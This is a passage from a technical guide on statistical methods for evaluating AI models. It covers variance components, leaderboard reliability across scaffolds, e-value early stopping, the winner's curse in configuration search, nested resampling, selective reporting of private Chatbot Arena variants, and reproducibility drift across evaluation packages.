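Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as normally distributed task difficulties, so the intervals are reliable only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

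The statistical models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, several AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple data tables and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the tables, while repeats are relatively more useful for the fallacies.

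Variance shares depend on the scale used. When Messing reanalysed the safety labels in log-odds, the share of variance from the interaction between response and judge rose from 44% to 87%, because nearly all responses were safe and small percentage differences near 100% are large in log-odds. The interaction was the largest source of variance in both analyses, but an evaluator cannot put log-odds components into a formula for percentage scores, or compare shares between two papers that used different scales.

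### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

Leaderboards for agents usually test each model in one or two scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used generalisability theory to work out which conclusions such leaderboards can support. It analysed 30,859 task attempts from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index collection.

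Their main measure is *reliability*, the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would hold up under new conditions, and 0 means it is all noise. For ranking models with n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the formula is

V_model / (V_model + V_model-task/n_t + V_model-scaffold/n_s + V_rest/(n_t n_s)).

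V_rest combines random variation between runs with the three-way interaction of model, task and scaffold. The formula omits differences in task difficulty and average differences between scaffolds because neither changes the ranking of models tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

With unlimited tasks, the terms with n_t disappear and leave

V_model / (V_model + V_model-scaffold/n_s).

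If the two components are equal, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold, or 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. Reaching 0.9 would take at least nine scaffolds, however many tasks are used.

Using the same data from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. If a model works especially well in one scaffold, that advantage counts as signal for a company choosing a complete system, but as noise for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

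Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. For ranking models on this benchmark, the money would be better spent on more scaffolds.

We can't tell from these data how many more scaffolds are needed. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). With this many tasks, that figure is close to V_model/(V_model + V_model-scaffold), so a reliability of 0.8 would take about 22 scaffolds at the central estimate, three at the upper end of the interval and about a thousand at the lower end.

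The interval is so wide because every benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. An ordinary 95% interval for a variance based on two draws runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. Hardy and colleagues used Bayesian methods, which narrow the interval by assuming in advance that enormous variances are unlikely. This assumption is reasonable, but for benchmarks with two scaffolds the interval depends heavily on it.

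The data are also sparse. On the programming benchmark USACO, 13 models and two scaffolds produced only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 models did. These data provide almost no evidence about whether different models work better with different scaffolds. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark, and one general-purpose scaffold provides most of the links between benchmarks, so if that scaffold is unusual, it affects the whole comparison.

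Treating these scaffolds as a sample is also questionable. Most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. The two are not interchangeable draws from a common population, so it is unclear which new scaffolds the reliability figures apply to. As in *MedicalHarness*, the figures also depend on which models are compared. If the comparison is limited to closely matched frontier models and V_model halves as a result, the reliability with one scaffold in the example above falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the benchmark has not changed.

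The basic result still holds. It follows from the formula that adding tasks cannot average out a preference for particular scaffolds, and the estimates show that such preferences are large on at least some benchmarks. The exact values for single benchmarks are much less reliable.

If the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, excluding the work of setting up the benchmarks, and give a reliability of about 0.71.

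Their pooled estimates also show what scaffolds would add. In log-odds, the components are about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for the interaction of model and benchmark, 0.13 for model and scaffold, and 0.30 for all three together. With nine benchmarks, one scaffold and many tasks, reliability is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/9 + 0.13 + 0.30/9) = 0.76.

Three scaffolds instead of one would raise it to 0.88.

Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled model ranking against four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for the pooled ranking and 0.46 for a ranking by plain average score. The pooled ranking agreed better with all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was clearly larger than chance could produce.

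### Stopping early without raising the error rate

A fixed plan uses the whole budget even if the answer is obvious halfway through. The evaluator could check the results as they come in and stop when a difference becomes statistically significant, but an ordinary test's false-positive rate holds only if she looks once. If two configurations are equally good and she tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, she will find a "significant" difference at some point about 14% of the time. Successive halving, which drops the weaker half of the configurations in each round, saves trials but doesn't control this error rate.

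An *e-value* lets an evaluator check results repeatedly without inflating her error rate. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, like the payout on a one-dollar bet that is fair, or worse than fair, under the hypothesis. She starts with one dollar and bets her whole balance on each new batch of data, so her balance is the product of the e-values so far. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that her balance ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every batch and reject the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

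Suppose she runs two configurations on the same tasks in random order, and tests the hypothesis that the new one is no better than the old. Tasks that both pass or both fail leave her balance unchanged. When only the new one passes, she multiplies the balance by 1.4, and when only the old one passes, by 0.6. If each is equally likely to win, the average of 1.4 and 0.6 is exactly 1, as the method requires. If the new configuration wins 12 of the first 14 tasks on which they differ, her balance is

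1.4¹² × 0.6² = 20.4,

and she can stop. The rule controls only the chance of a false conclusion. It does not remove the bias from stopping early, so the gap between the two scores will still tend to look too large.

*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) extends e-values to experiments with several factors. The method stops only once there is good evidence that the effects are too small to matter, which is useful for screening, where most factors probably do little. Every batch repeats the same balanced design, in which the factors of interest vary independently of background factors and of the interactions between the two, so those influences cancel out.

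In simulations with up to eight batches of 32 observations, the method stopped after an average of 1.4 batches when there was no meaningful effect, while an existing e-value method with randomly drawn settings averaged 7.7 batches. The new method wrongly dismissed a meaningful effect 5.8% of the time, which is consistent with its 5% target given 1,000 simulations. A rule that used earlier results to choose the direction of its next bet made this error 19.6% of the time, because its bets are no longer fair under every version of the hypothesis. An evaluator can't assume that the error guarantee holds just because an adaptive search uses a threshold of 20.

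Yu and colleagues also tried the method on prompts for a DeepSeek model, which had to prove a standard result in statistics. The factors of interest were whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included formulas. The background factors were the prompt's length and how precisely it described the role. The 16 resulting prompts were to run in eight batches, for a total of 128 responses. Each response earned up to six points for the steps of the proof and lost one point per thousand tokens. The method stopped after four batches, or 64 responses, with the conclusion that the two factors had a combined effect below the threshold of 0.5.

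They describe this threshold as about half a point on the scoring scale. But the analysis codes each factor's two levels as −1 and +1, so switching levels changes the score by twice the estimated coefficient. The coefficient for formulas is 0.283 in the full data, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 0.6 points, and some users would not call that negligible. The method also assumes normally distributed errors, which is questionable for a score built from six yes-or-no marks.

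The bigger limitation is that all 128 responses attempted the same exercise. In the variance formula, n_t is 1, so V_task-config does not shrink. Formulas in the prompt might help a lot on another proof, and more batches on this one would not have shown this.

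## Reporting the best configuration without overstating it

Reporting the winning score from a search over configurations almost always overstates the winner's performance, because that score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How large the error is

Suppose the evaluator tests 20 configurations on 100 tasks each, and every one of them truly solves 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

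50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59.3%.

Testing more configurations increases the overstatement, but slowly. The multiplier is 2.51 for 100 configurations and 3.24 for 1,000, so the expected top scores are about 63% and 66%.

Configurations differ in their true scores, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. In this example, true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the evaluator has 2,000 trials to divide between configurations and tasks. The figures below treat errors as independent and normal, which is a rough approximation when there are only 20 tasks.

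| Configurations × tasks | Winner's expected score in the search | Winner's expected true score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 200 | 63.5% | 61.3% | 2.2 |
| 20 × 100 | 67.6% | 62.7% | 4.9 |
| 50 × 40 | 75.3% | 62.8% | 12.5 |
| 100 × 20 | 84.5% | 61.7% | 22.8 |

The four plans find about equally good configurations, but the last plan's top score is 21 points higher than the first's. A reader who sees only the top scores would wrongly conclude that the last plan searched much better.

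Running every configuration on the same tasks reduces the inflation. Differences in task difficulty then cancel, so a configuration can win by luck only through errors that differ between configurations. If the shared draw of tasks accounts for half the variance of each score in the first example, the inflation falls from 9.3 to 6.6 points. The shared half of the variance remains as ordinary uncertainty, since the whole set may be easier than the tasks the evaluator cares about.

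Choosing a prompt can bias the reported score even though it doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing and reporting on the same labelled data, whatever the alternatives are. People sometimes miss this because *overfitting* usually means that a model has learned its training data too closely.

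Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of selection items, which stayed the same in every round. In a preregistered study, they compared the final score on those items with accuracy on 600 held-out items. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. A set of 256 items cut the excess to between 1 and 5 points.

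After the first rewrite, which often helped, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. Most of these models were small, and a stronger model might write fewer harmful versions. But published optimisers had the same problem. With 16 validation items, the gains reported by GEPA and MIPROv2 were too large by up to 26 and 7 points, respectively.

### Keeping the final tasks apart

The standard remedy is to choose on some tasks and report on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its guide of July 2026, recommends three separate sets:

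1. An exploratory set of two to five items, for reading the model's outputs and trying things by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and everything else.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until tuning is over.

The guide calls tuning on the reported data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set matters more than the set's share of the data. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points on a quarter of a 2,000-item benchmark (500 items) and 10 points on a quarter of the running example's 100 tasks (25 tasks).

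The final tasks can give a fair score only once. If the evaluator dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests again, these tasks have become tuning tasks. Testing several finalists on the final tasks and reporting only the best one has the same flaw. With five equally good finalists and 40 final tasks, the top score would be about 9 points too high if the errors are independent. The evaluator should choose one finalist before the final test, or report all five scores.

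The final test also needs enough tasks to be informative. The search plan in the first section gave the winner 15 attempts at each of 40 held-out tasks, but with the variance components from the previous section, the standard error of its score is still 6.0 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring both the starting and the current instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

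Evaluators testing agents also have to decide what to do about broken runs in the final test. Guidance from 2024 sorted failures into three kinds: "spurious" ones with an easy general fix, such as a crash or a refusal, "real" ones with no obvious fix, and trade-offs, where a fix for one task might harm another. Under this guidance, evaluators could repair a spurious failure even during the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. Its writers had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and they described their advice as informed guesses.

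The reasoning is sound, since a crash is weak evidence about the model's capability. But rerunning only failures gives the model extra chances to pass. If the evaluator mislabels 10 ordinary failures as spurious in a set of 100 tasks, and half of the reruns succeed, the score rises by 5 percentage points. She can limit this by writing the criteria for a spurious failure beforehand and by checking successes for faults too, since a broken grader can also pass a wrong answer. For current advice on agents, the International Network refers evaluators to NIST's AI 800-2 and to the *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The network's own guide does not cover agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

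### When there are only a few dozen tasks

Splitting a small benchmark makes the final score imprecise. With 40 tasks, the rule of thumb leaves about 10 for the final test, and a score near 50% on 10 tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

If the evaluator ignores this advice, tests 20 equally good configurations on all 40 tasks and reports the top score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. The unbiased estimate is therefore typically as far from the truth as the biased one. It is still better, because it can be either too high or too low and its confidence interval shows how large the error might be, whereas the biased score's interval would be centred on an inflated number.

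Splitting the tasks more evenly between the tuning set and the final set can help. Suppose again that true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. Moving 10 tasks from the tuning set to the final set, so that each has 20, would lower the expected true score of the chosen configuration by only about 1 point but reduce the standard error of the final score from 16 to 11 points.

**Nested resampling** lets every task serve both purposes, at different times. With 40 tasks, it works like this:

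1. Divide the tasks at random into five groups of eight.
2. Set one group aside and run the whole search on the other 32 tasks.
3. Score the winner on the eight tasks that the search did not use.
4. Do the same for each of the other groups, and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all 40 tasks to choose the configuration to use.

Each task contributes a score from a configuration that somebody chose without it, so the average is free of selection inflation. It also draws on 40 tasks instead of 10, which roughly halves the standard error. (The usual formula may understate that error somewhat, because the five searches share most of their tasks.)

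The result applies to the search procedure rather than to any one configuration, since the five winners may all be different. If the evaluator has run a fixed list of configurations on every task, she can repeat the selection using the stored scores, without new trials. With an adaptive search, she has to start afresh five times. A person who writes prompts by hand can't do this properly, because she can't forget the tasks she has seen.

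*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a related method that needs less computation because it doesn't rerun the search. SIREN freezes a shortlist of configurations after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. One part determines how much weight each configuration gets, and the other supplies the scores. The method needs tasks that the search never used, which a small benchmark lacks.

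In the main experiments, SIREN weights each shortlisted configuration in proportion to exp(score/τ), with scores between 0 and 1 and τ = 1. A configuration that scores 60% then gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 50%, so SIREN's estimate is close to a plain average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues find that the winner's score is higher than SIREN's estimate, part of the gap is probably a real difference between the winner and the rest of the shortlist. They acknowledge that their weighted rule may estimate something other than the performance of the configuration that the search returns. A much smaller τ would put most of the weight on the best configurations.

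**Shrinkage**, the weighted average that corrected the best score during Bayesian optimisation, needs no extra tasks. The evaluator pulls the winner's score towards the average of all the configurations:

estimate = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (winner's score − average),

where s² is the variance of the true scores and e² is the variance due to noise. Suppose 20 randomly drawn configurations average 50%, their scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and each has a standard error of 5. The observed variance is 36 and the noise accounts for 25, so s² is about 11. A winner that scored 62% gets an estimate of

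50 + 11/36 × 12 = 53.7%.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this correction for the choice among the four candidates in one round. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was on average 5.0 points too large, and shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out value. The correction was much less reliable for any single run, because the loop had to estimate the shrinkage factor from a few noisy scores. Shrinkage also cannot undo the inflation that builds up when a loop reuses the same items for many rounds. It can help an evaluator judge how much of a lead to believe, but it doesn't replace a final test.

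### The expected best of n configurations

Readers still can't tell from a held-out score how much searching it took. If one team tried 5 configurations and another tried 500, the second team's best configuration will probably score higher even if the models are equally good.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after n random configurations, for every n up to the number tested. In one example, they tried 50 random configurations for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 configurations and a neural network had it with more, so the better model depended on how many configurations the user could try.

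Their formula uses F(v), the share of tested configurations that scored v or less, and F⁻(v), the share that scored strictly less:

expected best of n = sum over scores v of v × (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ).

The term in brackets is the chance that v is the highest of n draws. Suppose five random configurations score 40%, 44%, 46%, 50% and 60%. For n = 2, the chance that both draws are at most 60% is 1, and the chance that both are below 60% is (4/5)² = 16/25, so 60% gets a weight of 9/25. The weights for 50%, 46%, 44% and 40% are 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, and the expected best score is 51.7%.

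This is slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula underestimates whenever n is above 1 and scores vary, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. The unbiased version averages the best score over all subsets of n different configurations, which is the calculation recommended earlier for prompts and scaffolds. With B configurations sorted from worst to best, the j-th score gets the weight

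C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, which gives 52.6%.

Both versions still include the luck in the search scores. As with the curve for scaffolds, the remedy is to use a second set of tasks. The evaluator ranks the configurations by their tuning scores but applies the same weights to their scores on the second set. The last column shows those scores for the five configurations, which are 45%, 42%, 49%, 50% and 54% in the same order.

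| Configurations tried | Original formula | Unbiased formula | Chosen on tuning tasks, scored on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 51.7% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 55.6% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 56.4% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

About half of the apparent gain from searching disappears in the last column. Producing that column requires running every configuration on the second set of tasks, and the evaluator must not use those results to change her choice.

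The curve assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't suit an adaptive search unless she repeats the whole search many times. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about what happens beyond the number of configurations tested. The right-hand end of the curve is also very uncertain because it depends on one or two top scores. Researchers usually get an interval by resampling the configurations, but when Tang and colleagues simulated this with 50 configurations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

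### Choosing among private variants

A model developer can inflate a model's score by testing several versions and publishing the best result. Messing simulated this using the variance components from his ideology test. A developer who tried 10 versions and reported the best gained an average of 0.26 points on the test's five-point scale without any real improvement. Averaging each score over five prompts and three judges cut the gain by 46%. Most of the noise in that test came from differences between judges, so using three judges with one prompt cut the gain by 30%, while using eight prompts with one judge cut it by only 12%.

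He then extends the result to 27 versions and estimates that the inflation is roughly 40% larger than with 10, which is too high. The expected maximum of normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.00 for 27, a rise of 30%, so the gain would be about 0.34 points. His own figure of 1.95 for 27 draws implies a rise of only 27%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and the votes determine each model's score. Providers did not have to publish the results of private tests. Messing writes that Meta published only the highest-scoring variant, but Singh and colleagues' data can't show this because they had no access to the private variants' final scores.

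How much such testing raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

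Much of the disagreement arises because the two simulations measure different things. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants differ in true quality, so part of the gain is real because the provider releases a version that voters prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, simulates identical submissions, so any gain is luck. Only the part of a gain that is due to luck makes the published score misleading about the model, but a provider with 27 chances to find a better version still has an advantage over a provider with one.

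Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of chance directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of about 21 points either side. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points and the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of only 5 points. The two results are compatible if the Cohere copies received fewer votes.

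LMArena points out that new votes reduce the inflation. If a released model collects as many new votes as it had before release, and the leaderboard pools them all, an 11-point error falls to about 5.5. Discarding the old votes would remove the error immediately. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score that includes pre-release votes stays marked as preliminary until enough new ones arrive. The new votes work much like a final test on held-out tasks, provided the public model is the same one that won in private testing.

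### Too little search and too much selection

The highest score from a search is subject to two opposing errors. Selecting on noise raises it above the winning configuration's true score, while stopping the search too soon leaves that true score below the best the model could reach. Suppose the winning configuration scored 59% in the search but has a true score of 50%, and an untested scaffold would score 70%. The reported 59% is then 9 points too high as an estimate of the winning configuration's score and 11 points too low as an estimate of the model's best.

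The inflation in the best configuration's score is a poor safety margin against having missed a better scaffold, even when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the two errors are unrelated. Doubling the number of tasks would shrink the inflation without making it any less likely that a better scaffold exists. A final test on held-out tasks corrects only the inflation, so its result is still a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who wants a safety margin should add it to the held-out score openly and explain its size.

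The UK AI Security Institute's checklist addresses both overstatement and understatement. To avoid overstating results, the institute asks researchers to set a proper baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot and prevent *data leakage*, where information from the final tasks reaches the tuning stage. It also asks them to find and fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, so that they don't understate what the model can do. The institute's teams also report negative results, which shows colleagues what has already failed.

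It makes sense for a body that advises a government on risk to worry mainly about underestimating dangerous capabilities, but a company choosing a product has more reason to worry about overstatement. The 2024 guidance on repairing failures included a useful check for underestimation. Evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to raise it. If the second team succeeds on tasks that neither team used for tuning, the first search was too small.

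## Recording and repeating a configuration search

A second team that wants to check a search usually starts by repeating some part of it. Four different things can be repeated.

| What the second team repeats | What it needs | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis of the saved logs | The raw outputs, the scoring code and the analysis code | The record is incomplete or somebody made a mistake |
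| One configuration | Every setting, the tasks, and the same model and tools | Chance, a change in the model or tools, or a setting nobody recorded |
| The whole search | The search rule, the task splits and whatever proposed the candidates | The outcome depends partly on luck, or the search procedure has changed |
| The conclusion, in another reasonable declared space | A second space that somebody could defend | The conclusion holds only for some configurations |

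Repeating the analysis takes very little compute and should give exactly the same numbers, because no model has to run again. Saved logs also let readers correct a bad analysis, such as the regression by Ackerman and colleagues.

A repeated search can succeed even if it picks a different winner, since many configurations may score almost the same. The second team should compare the two winners on the same held-out tasks. If repeated searches end with clearly different scores, the evaluator should report the spread. (If they agree, they may all have missed the same options.)

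An adaptive search can follow a different path when it is rerun, even with the same random seed, because one task that passes instead of failing can change the surrogate's next choice and every later one. But another team can *replay* the search by feeding the saved scores to the search program in order and checking that it proposes the configurations in the record. If it proposes a different configuration, the program has changed or someone overrode its choice.

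### Rerunning one configuration

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of the same configuration on tau-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and has to leave a shop's database in the right state. Each run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 on the same 15 tasks, with one attempt at each. The first run passed 11 tasks (0.733) and the second passed 13 (0.867). Two tasks went from fail to pass, and the other 13 had the same result both times.

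Each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 points. If chance flips are equally likely in both directions, two flips will go the same way half the time, so the rise is no evidence that the model or the service improved. The flip rate is also uncertain. Two flips in 15 is 13%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40%. The rerun does prove that temperature 0 did not make this configuration repeatable, since one changed result is enough.

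Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in all four scaffolds that come with tau-bench. GPT-4o had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 0.667 in its best and 0.400 in its worst, a difference of four tasks. Identical runs of Sonnet had differed by two tasks. The finding that model rankings depend on the scaffold is based on differences of only one or two tasks. No model's best and worst scaffolds differed significantly, and the researchers sensibly present these results as estimates rather than tests.

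Detecting a real change takes far more data. At a flip rate of 13%, an evaluator would need about 400 attempts before a suspected change and 400 after it, on the same tasks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift.

### Why an unchanged configuration drifts

**Nondeterminism at temperature 0.** At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely token, but the calculation behind that choice can vary slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the sum. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many requests together may change the order of addition when it is busy. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output may then differ. In tau-bench a model also plays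 the customer, so both sides of the conversation can vary.

Some services don't accept a temperature setting. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected it in other experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so both ran at their providers' defaults. A record should contain the request that the provider accepted, because the evaluator's settings file may not match it.

Two companies can host the same open model with different numerical precision or a different template around the prompt. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured the effect of precision by running three small models with weights compressed to 4 bits and again at 16 bits. Over 54 pairs of scores, the median change was 1.7 points, but five changes exceeded 5 points and the largest was 20.7. The three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons.

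**Provider updates.** A provider can change which model a name refers to, or change the safety filters or default settings. A dated model name helps, but the software around the model may still change, and the provider can withdraw the model. With an open model, the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights.

Tests that use live web tools are hard to repeat because search results and web pages change. Somebody may also post a benchmark's answers online, which can raise scores even though the model is the same. Saving every page the agent retrieves lets a second team check an old attempt. It helps less with a new attempt, because an agent that takes a different path will request pages nobody saved.

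An evaluator can watch for drift by rerunning a fixed reference configuration during the search. In the running example, 100 attempts each at the start, middle and end would use 300 of her 6,000 trials. At a flip rate of 13%, the difference between two of these runs has a standard error of 3.6 points, so she could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more. To limit the harm from smaller shifts, she can test a fixed list of configurations in random order. The order of an adaptive search can't be randomized, so she should retest its finalists side by side at the end.

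### The same settings in different packages

Two programs can also interpret the same settings differently. Li and colleagues ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three widely used evaluation packages, with each set to use 300 questions, no worked examples and no random sampling. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect.

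The packages partly measured different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the full text of each answer. HELM joined the text and ranked the results, while Inspect labelled the options A to D and compared the likelihoods of the letters. A model can favour the letter of the right option and still assign a low likelihood to its exact wording, so these methods can disagree even when the model, question and settings are identical.

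Each package also drew its own 300 questions. The difference between scores on two independent draws of that size has a standard error of about 4 points. That could explain much of the 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA, but not a gap of more than 20. Li and colleagues could not measure how much each cause contributed to the gaps without rewriting the tasks inside the packages. A second team therefore needs the package's name, version and task definition, as well as the list of settings.

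### Three models in 48 configurations

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether comparisons between models still hold when the configuration changes. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B), all compressed to 4 bits, and five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen (implicit hate speech), CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) and XSTest (refusal of harmless requests).

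They varied the prompt template (four levels), the number of worked examples (0, 3 or 5), the sampling (none, temperature 0.3 or temperature 0.7) and the scoring method. One scoring method extracts an answer from the model's text and works with all three kinds of sampling, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. The other compares the likelihoods of the possible answers and needs no sampling, which gives another 4 × 3 = 12. CrowS-Pairs allows only the second method. The whole grid therefore has

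3 models × (4 benchmarks × 48 + 12) = 612 cells,

where a cell is one model's score on one benchmark under one configuration. Every configuration used the same 292 questions from BBQ or 295 from each other benchmark. Scores with sampling are averages over five seeds.

The researchers required a documented reason for each setting they allowed. "Core" settings were supposed to match the defaults or variants of known benchmarks and packages. "Stress" settings (a step-by-step prompt and temperature 0.7) had only looser support in related work. The researchers wrote the rules into a file, committed it to version control, and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They fixed the settings, the forbidden combinations and the measure of reversals in advance, but chose which comparisons to highlight after seeing the results.

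This procedure is good but has weak points. No outside registry holds the file, and the May 2026 preprint withholds the identifier of the version-control entry, so readers cannot check its date. The researchers also chose temperature 0.3 themselves, although they classed it as core.

The reversal rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations in which the less frequent winner beat the other model. For the most evenly split pair on TruthfulQA, the less frequent winner won in 23 of 48 configurations, so the rate is 47.9%. The maximum is 50%, and zero means that no two configurations put the pair in opposite orders. Three models can finish in six orders, and the table shows how many of these appeared.

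| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest reversal rate | Orders reached, all settings | Orders reached, core settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing the configuration. Five of these orders appear with core settings, and the sixth appears only at temperature 0.7.

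Counting the different rankings exaggerates the problem, however, because it ignores noise. Three equally good models with independent errors would almost certainly produce all six possible rankings over 48 configurations. The count also lists tied models alphabetically, so a tie can add a ranking. All three models had the same lowest score on XSTest, 50.5%, which may mean that each model had a configuration in which it gave one answer to every question.

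The reversal rate has a similar weakness, because two models of equal quality would have a rate near 50% even if the configuration had no effect. But at least one reversal on TruthfulQA is too large to be noise. With the simplest prompt, Yi led Mistral by at least 15 points when a program extracted the answers, but trailed it when the program compared likelihoods.

That reversal comes from the scoring method, as do many of the others on TruthfulQA. The models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations when only likelihood scoring was used, while the highest reversal rate with extracted answers alone was 36.1%. Mixing the two methods does not explain the result on XSTest and ToxiGen, where extracted answers alone gave slightly more reversals than the full grid.

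In a small follow-up, Li and colleagues tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B, in four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configurations shrank from 34.6 points for the small Qwen to 6.8 for the large one, and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both. The XSTest result may therefore not apply to larger models, but the problem on TruthfulQA probably persists in them.

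### What the record should hold

Someone who wants to attempt all four kinds of repeat needs the following.

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Declared space and sampling rule | Every level and range, the forbidden combinations, and the weight of each configuration |
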